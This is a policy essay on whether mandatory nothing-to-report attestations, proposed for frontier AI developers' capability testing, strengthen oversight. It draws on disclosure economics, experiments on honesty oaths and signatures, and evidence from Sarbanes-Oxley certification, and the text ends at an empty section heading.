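# Do mandatory nothing-to-report attestations strengthen or hollow out AI oversight?

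## What a nothing-to-report attestation is and how it could change behaviour

A nothing-to-report attestation is a required statement, signed or filed, that there is nothing to disclose on a named matter. Variants exist in company accounting, clinical trials, drug safety, campus crime statistics, polio surveillance and cybersecurity. Policymakers now have to decide whether to require one from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A developer would then have to state that its tests of a model found no dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

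A nothing-to-report attestation is a type of null report, which is any report, signed or unsigned, whose content is "none", "zero" or "no change". A null report is a false null if there was something to report. This can happen because someone lied, someone made an honest mistake, or nobody looked.

Supporters of nothing-to-report attestations argue that people who are willing to keep quiet about a problem will hesitate to deny it in writing. Sceptics answer that a form on which nearly everyone writes "none" soon stops being informative.

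### Silence, voluntary disclosure and incident reports

Where no reporting rule exists, an organisation can keep bad news to itself, and if it does publish something, it decides what and how much. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working inside AI developers, describes a range of public disclosure from nothing at all, through a bare statement that a review took place, to detailed and continuing reports. Outsiders who read the bare statement learn that somebody looked but not what they found, whereas a badly drafted attestation gives them a result without any account of how it was reached.

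A duty to report incidents applies when an incident occurs. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, give the example of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration, which requires a written safety report when a patient on an experimental drug has an adverse experience that is "both serious and unexpected". Between such events, the company owes no report of this kind. A regulator that receives no reports for a year therefore cannot tell whether nothing happened, the company concealed something, or the company was not paying attention.

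An attestation is due on a set date whether or not there is anything to report. If the regulator also keeps a register, a list made in advance of who must report on what, it can spot a missing statement the day after the deadline. This is useful even before anyone checks whether the statements are true.

### Three meanings of "nothing to report"

"Nothing to report" can mean that nothing reportable happened, that the organisation looked and found nothing, or that it did not look. Readers want to know the first is true, but signers can usually vouch only for the second, which covers anything from weeks of determined searching to a brief check. How much a failed search proves depends on how many attempts were made and how good they were. An organisation that never looked can often give the same answer on the form as one that searched thoroughly.

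*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), for example, examines AI tools that search computer code for security flaws. These tools skip some material, such as every file in a folder of tests. The study counts a skipped item as disclosed if the output names it under a label such as "skipped" or "excluded", or if the output includes a count of skipped items that changed because of the omission and that a reader can connect to the item. OpenAnt passes because it writes the number of skipped test files into its results file. Any other omission is silent, and a user with a clean report cannot tell which code the tool searched and which it skipped. The standard is fairly generous, since a line deep in a results file counts even when the headline report omits it. It could still serve as a drafting rule for attestations, requiring a signer who writes "none" to also list what nobody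 examined.

### Why silence can hide bad news

The economic theory of disclosure begins with the surprising result that a seller should not be able to hide anything by staying silent. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between zero and 100 apples. They know that the seller has counted them and may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Whatever the number, the seller does best by stating it.

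Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, show the steps using student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades. The rest then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of the unrevealed grades drops to 2.45, and students above that reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until no student gains by staying silent.

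Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows a fixed number of facts about a product and can conceal them but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", in Milgrom's phrase, and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this argument depends on the buyer being able to verify both each fact and the statement "I have reported everything I know." A nothing-to-report attestation is almost the same as that statement. The buyer in the model can check it without effort, but in practice someone signs the attestation and the reader has to decide how far to trust the signature.

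Dye (1985) dropped a different assumption, that everyone knows the seller has counted the apples. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye set out to explain why managers withhold news that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In the version of the model that Smith presents, there is some probability *p* that the manager has learned nothing and cannot prove it. If every informed manager disclosed, only uninformed managers would stay silent, and the market would value a silent firm as average. A manager with bad news would then do better by staying silent, so full disclosure would break down.

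What replaces it is a threshold *T*. Informed managers with news better than *T* disclose, those with worse news stay silent, and *T* is the price the market pays for a silent firm:

T = [p·μ + (1 − p)·F(T)·E(x | x < T)] / [p + (1 − p)·F(T)]

Here μ is the average value of all firms, F(T) is the share of firms worth less than T, and E(x | x < T) is the average value of those firms. The formula is a weighted average of the values of firms that are silent because they know nothing and firms that are silent to hide what they know.

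If half the students do not know their own grade, the threshold below which the others stay silent is about 2.83, and 41% of those who know their grade hide it. Even if only one student in ten does not know, the threshold is about 2.48 and 24% of the informed students still hide their grade. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews later models of this family and finds the same theme: unravelling fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

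The theory does not fully explain what firms disclose. Smith notes that firms also keep quiet because disclosure can hurt them, for example by helping competitors, and that managers publish bad news more often than the models predict, perhaps to protect a reputation or avoid being sued. Laboratory experiments can test whether ordinary readers are as suspicious of silence as Milgrom's buyer. Dye's mechanism should matter most where outsiders cannot tell whether the organisation has learned anything yet. Smith's example is the clinical trial, whose results arrive at times outsiders do not know. A company's internal testing of an AI model looks similar.

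### What a required denial removes, and what it leaves

In Dye's model, a manager with bad news can hide it by staying silent, because outsiders can't distinguish them from a manager who knows nothing. If both must file an attestation, silence no longer hides the news. The manager who knows nothing can truthfully sign "I know of nothing", while the one with bad news must disclose it, sign a false statement, or miss the filing, and a register exposes a missed filing.

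In American securities law, a false statement can expose a company to lawsuits that silence would not. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a company whose subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. An international regulation was about to cap the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5%. The company's public offering documents did not discuss the cap, and its shares fell 41% when it announced a drop in contracted storage. Shareholders sued, citing a rule that requires companies to disclose such known trends. The Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" cannot support a private suit under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), even where a duty to disclose exists. Investors need a statement that was untrue, or one that the omission made misleading. The securities regulator can still punish the omission. But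 if the company had been required to write "we know of no such trend", investors would have had a statement to sue over.

A one-word denial can be a criminal false statement. In *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents visited a former union officer at home and asked whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented. He answered "no". The Court upheld his conviction for making a false statement, rejecting the view of several lower courts that a bare denial of guilt should not count. It reasoned that his right to stay silent did not include a right to lie. His answer did not mislead the agents, who already had company records showing the payments, but that made no difference. Those records also made the case easy to prove, and few regulators have such records when they read a null report.

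Grossman argues that a seller who makes a claim but refuses to guarantee it tells the buyer no more than a seller who says nothing. Likewise, a nothing-to-report attestation is no more informative than silence if there is no penalty for making it falsely, or if nobody could ever check it.

Requiring a denial also does not make the signer learn anything more. Dye's model assumes that chance determines who is informed, but in practice an organisation decides how hard to look, and a company that has avoided finding out can truthfully say "we know of nothing". The signer also chooses the test, unless a rule specifies it. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, analyse sellers who choose which test to run on their own product and conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. If the developer sets the standard for a pass, an attestation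 that "the model passed" means only that it met that standard.

### Two rival hypotheses

According to the deterrence hypothesis, a required denial changes conduct in three ways. It creates liability that silence did not. It forces an internal search, because a careful signer will want to know what colleagues have found. It also makes one named officer responsible for a problem that many employees partly knew about.

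According to the paperwork hypothesis, the same requirement becomes less effective over time. Repeated denials turn into boilerplate that a junior employee copies from last year's form. Organisations learn that the safest way to sign truthfully is to avoid finding out whether there is anything to report. Readers feel reassured by a document that contains no information, and may relax checks they would otherwise have kept.

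In theory, greater liability can either increase or reduce disclosure. Dye showed in 2017 that raising the damages a seller owes for concealing news can lead to less disclosure, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) recount in *Damages and Materiality*. Buyers who expect compensation pay more for a silent firm, which makes silence more attractive. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's own model, which tracks a manager's decisions over time, higher damages can under some conditions lead the manager to switch to disclosing everything, including bad news. Both results concern penalties for silence, so they apply to false denials only by analogy. Dye's effect also depends on the damages going to the buyers, so a fine paid to the state or a criminal charge against the signer should not produce it.

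The worry about not looking has firmer support. In Polinsky and Shavell's model a firm can pay a cost *k* to learn how much harm its product will do. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish a good result and bury a bad one, so looking is a fairly safe bet. If disclosure is mandatory, the firm must publish either way, while a firm that never looked gets treated as average. Looking is then worth only

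E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

that is, the firm's average profit when consumers know the harm *h*, minus its profit when they assume average harm. This is less than the value of looking under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms look. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either regime can leave society better off, depending on whether the extra candour outweighs the lost information.

They add that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could also regulate how firms look for risks. Regulators already do this on a small scale. American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, and mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame and observe it for 30 minutes. But regulators seldom know enough to specify the right search. The model probably somewhat overstates how much firms gain from staying ignorant. Polinsky and Shavell note that if firms have private hunches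 about their products, consumers will suspect a firm that chose not to look and assume its product is worse than average.

Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, meaning legal protection for organisations that report risks early. A law can combine this protection with the penalties for false attestations on which the deterrence hypothesis relies. A signer who knows of a problem would then have more reason to report it, because admitting it would bring protection while falsely denying it would risk punishment.

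### A worked example

The value of a null report depends on how likely the organisation is to find a problem that exists (the detection rate) and how likely it is to report a problem it has found (the candour rate).

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organisations, 200 have a problem. Of these, 100 find it (a detection rate of 50%), and 60 of those report it (a candour rate of 60%). The 40 that conceal their problem and the 100 that never find it all file false null reports, which is 70% of the organisations with a problem. If nobody reports a problem that does not exist, the other 800 organisations also file null reports, making 940 in total. A null report therefore lowers the chance that an organisation has a problem from 20% to 14.9% (140 out of 940).

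In general, with prior chance π, detection rate *d* and candour rate *c*, the chance of a problem behind a null is

π(1 − dc) / (1 − πdc)

The table varies the two rates and leaves the prior chance at 20%.

| Detection rate | Candour rate | Problems reported | False nulls | All nulls | Chance of a problem behind a null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60 | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 900 | 11.1% |
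| 90% | 60% | 108 | 92 | 892 | 10.3% |
| 90% | 100% | 180 | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 100% | 60 | 140 | 940 | 14.9% |

Fear of signing a false statement could at most make every organisation candid, which would lower the figure only to 11.1%, because just 40 of the original 140 false nulls are lies and organisations signed the other 100 in good faith. Better detection alone would lower it to 10.3%, and both changes together would lower it to 2.4%.

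The last row shows the most awkward version of the paperwork hypothesis. Suppose the attestation eliminates lying, but organisations respond by searching less, so the detection rate falls from 50% to 30%. A null report is then exactly as informative as it was before. A regulator who counted the filings would find 60 disclosures and 940 nulls under both the old rule and the new one.

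## Experiments on oaths, signatures and direct questions

The deterrence hypothesis predicts that people who would otherwise keep quiet about a problem will admit it when the only alternative is a false denial. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this prediction, mostly on students and online workers with small sums of money at stake. Participants usually know the truth from the start, so the results bear on the candour rate but hardly on the detection rate.

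### Staying silent and being asked

Withholding information succeeds more often in the laboratory than Milgrom's theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing information unless they had repeated feedback, and senders, on average, correctly predicted how receivers would react. A regulator who seldom learns what a silent company was hiding gets little such feedback, which is an argument against allowing silence.

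Direct questions can also lead people to lie outright, however. In scenario studies by Schweitzer and Croson (1999), summarised in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018), participants who imagined being asked a direct question were less likely to lie by omission than those who imagined that nobody asked, but more likely to say something false. A required denial will probably lead some people to lie when they could otherwise have stayed silent.

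Minson and colleagues then compared three ways of asking. In one experiment, 219 people sold a used iPod over online chat and earned a bonus of 5% of the price. Sellers knew that the iPod had frozen twice and lost all its music. A scripted buyer asked "What can you tell me about it?", "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" or "What problems does it have?" In another experiment, participants played a hiring manager who would earn an extra $1 if a candidate took the job, and the candidate asked about the firm's culture, which had led junior staff to sue. A larger online experiment asked people about their own conduct at work, such as taking a sick day when well. The table gives the share of participants who disclosed the problem.

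| Experiment | Participants | General question | Question presuming no problem | Question presuming a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own conduct at work | 900 | 0% | 18.8% | 28.0% |
| Staff complaints at the firm | 101 | 12.1% | 39.4% | 100% |
| Faulty iPod | 219 | 8.1% | 61.1% | 89.0% |

Many nothing-to-report attestations resemble the question that presumes no problem, because the officer signs a sentence that already denies one. On these figures, such a sentence should prompt far more disclosure than an open invitation to comment, but less than a form that asks which problems the company found and leaves the officer to write "none". Every participant in the iPod and hiring experiments had something to disclose, so neither experiment could test whether a loaded question also produces false admissions. A fourth experiment found that people thought worse of someone who asked assertively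 about uncommon behaviour, although a regulator can probably bear that more easily than a job candidate.

Minson and colleagues explain part of the difference in honesty by how much sellers thought the iPod buyer knew. Sellers rated the buyer's knowledge at 2.3 out of 5 after the general question, 3.2 after the question presuming no problem and 3.7 after the question presuming one. People seem to take a pointed question as a sign that the asker already knows something and will press the matter. A printed form that goes to every company every year gives no such sign, so its effect may depend on whether companies expect someone to check. Hanmer, Banks and White (2013), whose work Minson and colleagues review, found that survey respondents who expected researchers to verify their answers admitted more often that they had not voted.

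Direct questions can also backfire. John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011), covered in the same review, found that people admitted to unethical behaviour less often when asked a single direct question than when they could reveal their conduct by choosing which of two questions to answer.

### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known finding about signatures has been discredited. In 2012 Shu and four colleagues reported in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people were more honest if they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. In their first laboratory experiment, 101 students reported their scores on maths puzzles that paid $1 each. Of those who signed at the bottom, 79% overstated their score, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer, those who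 signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Governments in several countries tried the idea on their forms.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants, run by a team that included all five original authors. None of the six showed that signing first made people more honest. One was a direct replication of the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, large enough to detect an effect about a seventh the size of the original. The paper also cites a trial by a British local authority that found no significant difference between signing at the top and at the bottom of a form.

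The replication team posted the original data, and in 2021 Data Colada, a blog on research methods, published an analysis of the insurance figures, most of it by anonymous researchers. Real mileages cluster around a middle value, but in this file as many customers had driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. People often round an odometer reading when they write it down, yet the second set of readings showed no rounding. Somebody had fabricated the data, though nobody could tell from the file who had done it. The journal retracted the paper that year. A later post on the blog, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), presented evidence that someone had also tampered with the puzzle experiment by moving spreadsheet rows from one condition to another. Eight suspicious rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

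According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, a journal issued an expression of concern in 2024 about whether the results of another dishonesty paper by one of the five authors, published in 2008, would replicate.

For attestations, whether signing has any effect matters more than where the signature goes, but there is little evidence on it. Kristal and colleagues know of two comparisons between signing at the bottom and not signing, and neither found a difference. They draw no conclusion from these comparisons, one of which comes from the retracted paper.

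### Which oaths worked

Better evidence comes from *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. The team recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who earned about 50p each by sorting numbers and then declared their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They could keep more by declaring less, without being punished. One group took no oath, and each of the others took one of 21 oaths.

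Across all 21 oaths, taking an oath raised the average share of income that people declared from 82.3% to 86.2%. Ten of them did significantly better than no oath after the team corrected for the number of comparisons, with gains of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

| Oath | Average share of income declared | Participants who under-declared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to "provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
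| Promise naming the exact figure to report | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, plus "misreporting is forbidden" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% |
| Promise sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Plain promise, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |

The plain promise was not among the ten successes. Oaths that left little room for misunderstanding did best, while appeals to honour, trust and character did little. This ranking is only suggestive, because none of the 20 elaborated oaths beat the plain one after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Retyping the oath instead of ticking a box made no substantial difference overall, but for the most successful oath it raised the gain from 5.0 to 12.6 points, which hints that effort matters when the words are specific. Experts were no better than laypeople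 at predicting how the oaths would rank.

Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely, who co-wrote the retracted 2012 paper, were among the many collaborators on this experiment. Zickfeld handled and analysed the data. The team registered its plans in advance and posted its datasets, so outsiders can check the work as they could not check the 2012 paper when it came out.

The experiment has a more serious limitation as evidence about mandatory attestations. Every participant had to declare an income, including those who took no oath, so the experiment compares sworn statements with unsworn ones, not with silence. The team also did not test the same sentences without the promise, so the gains might come entirely from reminding people of the rule.

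Other studies point to small effects. A meta-analysis of 124 results, which Zickfeld and colleagues discuss, found that oaths and similar pledges had an average benefit of 0.27 standard deviations. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings reduced this to as little as 0.14. Zickfeld and colleagues' own figure was 0.09. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a benefit of 0.13 across a series of studies, although the oath made people less honest in one of them.

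### A yes/no box on the American tax return

The United States income tax return is a field example with real penalties. On Schedule B, which covers interest and dividends, taxpayers must tick "yes" or "no" to show whether they had a foreign financial account, and they sign the return under penalty of perjury. Those with large enough accounts must also file a separate report, and the penalty for failing to file is much higher if the failure was wilful.

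The defendant in *United States v. Williams* (2012) had deposited more than $7 million in two Swiss accounts. He ticked "no" on his 2000 return and did not file the separate report on time. He argued that he had never read the question. The trial judge found that his failure to file was not wilful, but the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that finding by two votes to one. It treated his signature as initial evidence that he knew what the return contained, and held that ignoring the question was at least reckless.

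This partly answers the paperwork hypothesis, since a signer who treats the form as boilerplate can still be liable for what it contains. But the box did not make Williams admit to the accounts, which the authorities already knew about when he signed. As in *Brogan*, the false "no" helped to punish concealment that investigators had uncovered by other means. One lawsuit also cannot show how many taxpayers ticked "yes" because the box was there.

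### From small sums to company officers

Gains in candour seem to make null reports only modestly more reliable when organisations may not have found their own problems. In the earlier hypothetical, 200 of 1,000 organisations have a problem and half of those know about it. If the candour rate matched the share of honest participants in the tax game, the best oath would raise it from 69% to 82%. The chance that an organisation reporting nothing has a problem would then fall from 14.1% to 12.9%. Candour rates from the three iPod questions cover a wider range and would put that chance at 19.4%, 14.8% and 12.2%, compared with 11.1% under perfect candour.

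There is some direct evidence that an oath does not make people work harder to find the answer. Jacquemet, James and colleagues (2021), in *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?*, paid online workers to flip coins and report the number of heads. Swearing on their honour to tell the truth cut the share of workers who told "big" lies by roughly 27%, but had no effect on shirking. A worker who reports a number without flipping the coins is much like an officer who signs "none" without asking anyone to look.

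The participants most like executives were in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, where they sent messages that could mislead another player. Offering them a truth-telling oath reduced dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The oath worked much better against selfish lies than against lies that benefited both players. That could matter inside a company, where an officer may believe a denial protects colleagues and investors as well as the officer's own job.

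These effect sizes should not be applied to company officers. A typical participant in the tax game could gain about 17p by declaring nothing, whereas a company might lose a product launch by disclosing honestly. But no participant faced prosecution, so the experiments also leave out the main force on which the deterrence hypothesis relies.

A careful lawyer may insist on a search before the client signs, but may also narrow the attestation's wording until the client can sign it truthfully. Minson and colleagues count truthful statements that create a misleading impression as a form of deception, and company lawyers are far better placed to write them than someone selling an iPod. The finding about specific wording is therefore the most likely to hold for companies outside the laboratory, provided that the regulator writes the attestation and the company cannot edit it.

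The largest gap in the evidence is the effect of repetition. Participants in the tax game took their oath once, minutes before or after the task. An officer may sign the same sentence every year for a decade, and the paperwork hypothesis is mainly about the later years.

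## Executives certifying company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Since 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies have had to certify their accounts in every quarterly and annual report. Congress imposed this requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after accounting scandals at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom ended in huge bankruptcies. Unlike participants in the oath experiments, these officers can go to prison for a false statement, and many have signed much the same words dozens of times.

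### What officers and auditors sign

Filing false accounts was already a crime before the Act. Anyone who did so knowingly and wilfully could face ten years in prison, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2004), a pro-business legal group. A 1977 law also required companies to keep accurate books and internal controls (routine checks against error and theft, such as requiring two signatures on a large payment). Lacey, George and Stoltenberg (2005) explain in *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* that the Act's innovation was to make chief executives personally answerable.

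Under section 302, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §7241*, the officers state that they tested their controls within the previous 90 days, and that they told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness and any fraud involving management, however small. Section 906, reproduced in vLex's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, requires a second signed statement that the report fully complies with securities law. According to the text on govinfo, the federal government's document service, the maximum penalty for an officer who wilfully signs while knowing that the report falls short is 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

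Section 404(a) requires management to assess every year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to give an opinion as well. Management may not call the controls effective if it has found a material weakness, which is a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts in time.

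A report that controls are effective is a null report. Having a material weakness is not an offence, so an officer can always answer both honestly and lawfully. Coates (2025), a Harvard law professor, points out in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that even the largest companies are allowed to run weak controls as long as they disclose them. He adds that many choose the risk of theft over the expense of better controls.

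Many companies report that they have nothing to disclose without an auditor checking the claim. Section 404(b) requires that check at companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares, and at those with at least $75 million of such shares and $100 million in revenue. Smaller companies are exempt, as are most newly listed ones for up to five years. Researchers can therefore compare nothing-to-report statements that rest on the signer's word with those an auditor has checked. Legislators face a similar choice over whether to require outside checks of AI developers' statements.

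### Sub-certification

The chief executive of a large company cannot know whether a distant subsidiary recorded a sale too early. Many companies therefore use sub-certification, in which managers sign statements to the managers above them. A plant's accountant might certify the plant's figures to the head of the division, who certifies the division's figures to the finance chief. This chain is the most plausible way for certification by top executives to make staff below them look for problems, which could raise the detection rate as well as the candour rate.

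A manager's refusal to sign can be as useful as a signature, because it alerts senior managers to a doubt. Lynn (2022), writing for securities lawyers, suggests that companies ask whether they have a plan for a manager who refuses and whether a committee periodically reviews the process. There is little public evidence on how often sub-certification uncovers a problem.

The chain can also fail when each person relies on someone else's assurance. Cooley's *Executives Charged with Filing False SOX Certifications* quotes a complaint by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, against a chief executive named Kushner. According to the complaint, he signed a company filing and its certification without reading either, because a director had told him they were accurate. The filing contained errors that the auditors had pointed out to him and other executives earlier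 that day. Like the taxpayer who said he had never read the question about foreign accounts, Kushner faced liability for treating the form as a formality. But having to sign had not led him to do even the little checking that would have exposed the errors.

### How often companies warned investors

To measure false nulls, researchers need to know which companies had a weakness, including those that didn't report it. Rice and Weber, in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), used restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. They selected restating companies whose controls were weak when they issued the faulty accounts, then read the control reports filed with those accounts.

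Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness. The others and their auditors had called the controls effective. In this sample, the detection rate multiplied by the candour rate was therefore about 0.32, close to the 0.30 in the earlier worked example. The proportion that reported a weakness also fell over time.

Rice and Weber tried to separate failure to find a weakness from failure to disclose it. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. Companies reported more often if they were in poor financial health, had earlier accounting problems, had auditors who put in more effort, or had recently changed managers or auditors. More auditor effort probably improves detection, whereas a need for capital gives managers a reason to conceal what they have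 found. A new finance chief may also find it easier to admit to a weakness left by a predecessor.

A second study, by Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that 134 had warned of a material weakness beforehand and 525 had not. Of the 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. So of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, 134 (30%) had given a warning before restating.

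Later figures are no better. GAO cites a 2023 study of auditors' opinions at companies that later restated their accounts, and a 2017 study of accounting frauds. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025) cites figures from the Center for Audit Quality, an audit industry body. Cunningham, a critic of section 404(b), gave this testimony at the same hearing as Coates.

| Cases examined | What counted as a warning | Share with a warning |
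|---|---|---|
| Restating companies with weak controls | Material weakness reported with the faulty accounts | 32.4% |
| 448 restating companies that ever admitted a weakness | Material weakness reported before the restatement | 30% |
| Companies that later restated (2023 study) | Adverse auditor opinion during the misstatement or the year before | 34% |
| 127 accounting frauds (2017 study) | Auditor report of a material weakness beforehand | 28% |
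| Material restatements, 2013–2022 | Control report citing the issue that led to the restatement | 8–26%, depending on the year |

The last row is lowest partly because it uses the strictest test, counting only reports that identified the specific problem. Between 50% and 60% of control reports identified the problem only after the company had announced the restatement. In the 2023 study, 66% of companies had favourable opinions that were likewise revised once the problem was public.

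### Why a false null was the safer choice

Rice, Weber and Wu also compared what happened to the two groups after they restated. Companies that had warned investors about weak controls were about 6% more likely to face SEC action and 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action lawsuit than companies that had wrongly called their controls effective. They were also 15% to 26% more likely to lose a top manager within a year and 6% to 9% more likely to change auditors. If the law worked, the researchers expected the companies that had given no warning to be treated more harshly. The comparison allowed for the size and duration of the misstatement and for the fall in the share price. The pattern was the same among companies with evidence of deliberate misstatement.

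Rice, Weber and Wu think that a company's warning of weak controls became evidence against it. After giving the warning, the company could hardly claim that its managers had been unaware of the conditions behind the false accounts, whereas a company that had reported effective controls still could. They think the warning also helped the SEC pick cases it could win. The deterrence hypothesis depends on a false denial adding to the signer's liability, but falsely reporting effective controls seems to have preserved a defence.

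The incentive is easy to write down. A company that knows of a weakness gains by disclosing it only if

D + r₁P₁ < r₀P₀

Here *D* is the immediate cost of disclosure, r₁ and r₀ are the chances of a later restatement after a warning and after a false nothing-to-report attestation, and P₁ and P₀ are the penalties for a restatement in each case. Rice, Weber and Wu found that P₁ was at least as large as P₀. *D* can also be substantial. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues, whose work Coates cites, found that the return shareholders demanded moved by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points after auditors confirmed a change in the quality of a company's controls.

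Disclosure could still benefit a company if it led to repairs that made a restatement much less likely. But the company can also lower that risk by reporting that its controls are effective and repairing them quietly, without incurring *D* or creating evidence against its managers. The law would reverse this calculation only if penalties for a false null exceeded those for an admitted weakness by enough to outweigh the disadvantages of admitting it.

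Both studies examine only companies that restated, so they may understate how often companies disclose weaknesses. Suppose 200 companies have a weakness and half disclose it. If 40 of the companies that didn't disclose later restate, but only 20 of those that did because the rest fixed the problem in time, researchers will see 60 restatements and find that a third of these companies disclosed their weakness, when the true figure for all 200 is half. Cunningham cites a study of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006, in which 59% fixed them within a year, so repairs could distort the results noticeably. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their findings may not extend to weaknesses that never led to a restatement.

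Selection could also explain part of the difference in penalties. A company that warned of a weakness and then had to restate had failed to fix a problem it knew about. Shareholders and directors may have been punishing that failure rather than the earlier warning. Either way, a finance chief deciding what to sign would see that restatements drew heavier penalties when a warning had come first.

### Self-certified and audited reports

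*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) studied companies exempt from having an auditor check management's report on controls. It estimated that about 9.3% of the exempt companies that called their controls effective actually had ineffective ones, according to a summary on the legal blog freewritings.law. Auditor attestation reduced this to 5.8%, a drop of somewhat more than a third. Both figures estimate the chance of a problem behind a null, the quantity in the final column of the earlier worked example.

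Ge and colleagues estimate that exempt companies saved $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimate that operating performance was $719 million lower at companies that did not repair weaknesses they had failed to report, and that a $935 million fall in market value was delayed because investors did not know about the weaknesses. The last two sums should not simply be added together, because a delayed fall in share prices mainly moves losses from people who sold early to people who bought from them, whereas poorer operating performance is a loss to the company. Even without the delayed fall, the estimated cost is nearly twice the saving. Shareholders in all exempt companies share the saving, but the costs fall on shareholders in the minority that misreported.

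The 9.3% estimate also suggests more candour than the restatement studies do. Cunningham reports that the share of exempt companies whose managers called their controls ineffective rose from 27.4% in 2007 to a peak of 42.4% in 2014. If 35% of such companies admit a weakness, and 9.3% of the other 65% have one that they missed or concealed, then about 35 of every 41 companies with a weakness report it, or 85%. This calculation is very rough and combines different samples, but it suggests that ordinary small companies admit weaknesses far more readily than companies whose accounts later prove wrong. Attestations may therefore be least reliable where the stakes are highest.

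McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found less benefit from auditors. They compared companies with between $25 million and $125 million of public shares from 2004 to 2015. Companies just above and just below the $75 million threshold should be similar, except that generally only those above it need an auditor's opinion. Complying with section 404(b) raised audit fees by about 50% and overheads by about 25%, but the researchers found no evidence that audited control reports predicted restatements better or that the accounts were more reliable.

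They considered a more favourable explanation, that auditors might get the worst weaknesses fixed and leave only minor ones to report, making the reports look uninformative. If so, the audited companies should have had better accounts, but they did not. Cunningham, however, cites another comparison around the threshold, in which companies subject to section 404(b) made less use of the accounting adjustments that let managers make profits look better. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the gain from an auditor's check on small companies remains uncertain.

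### Prosecutions and civil penalties

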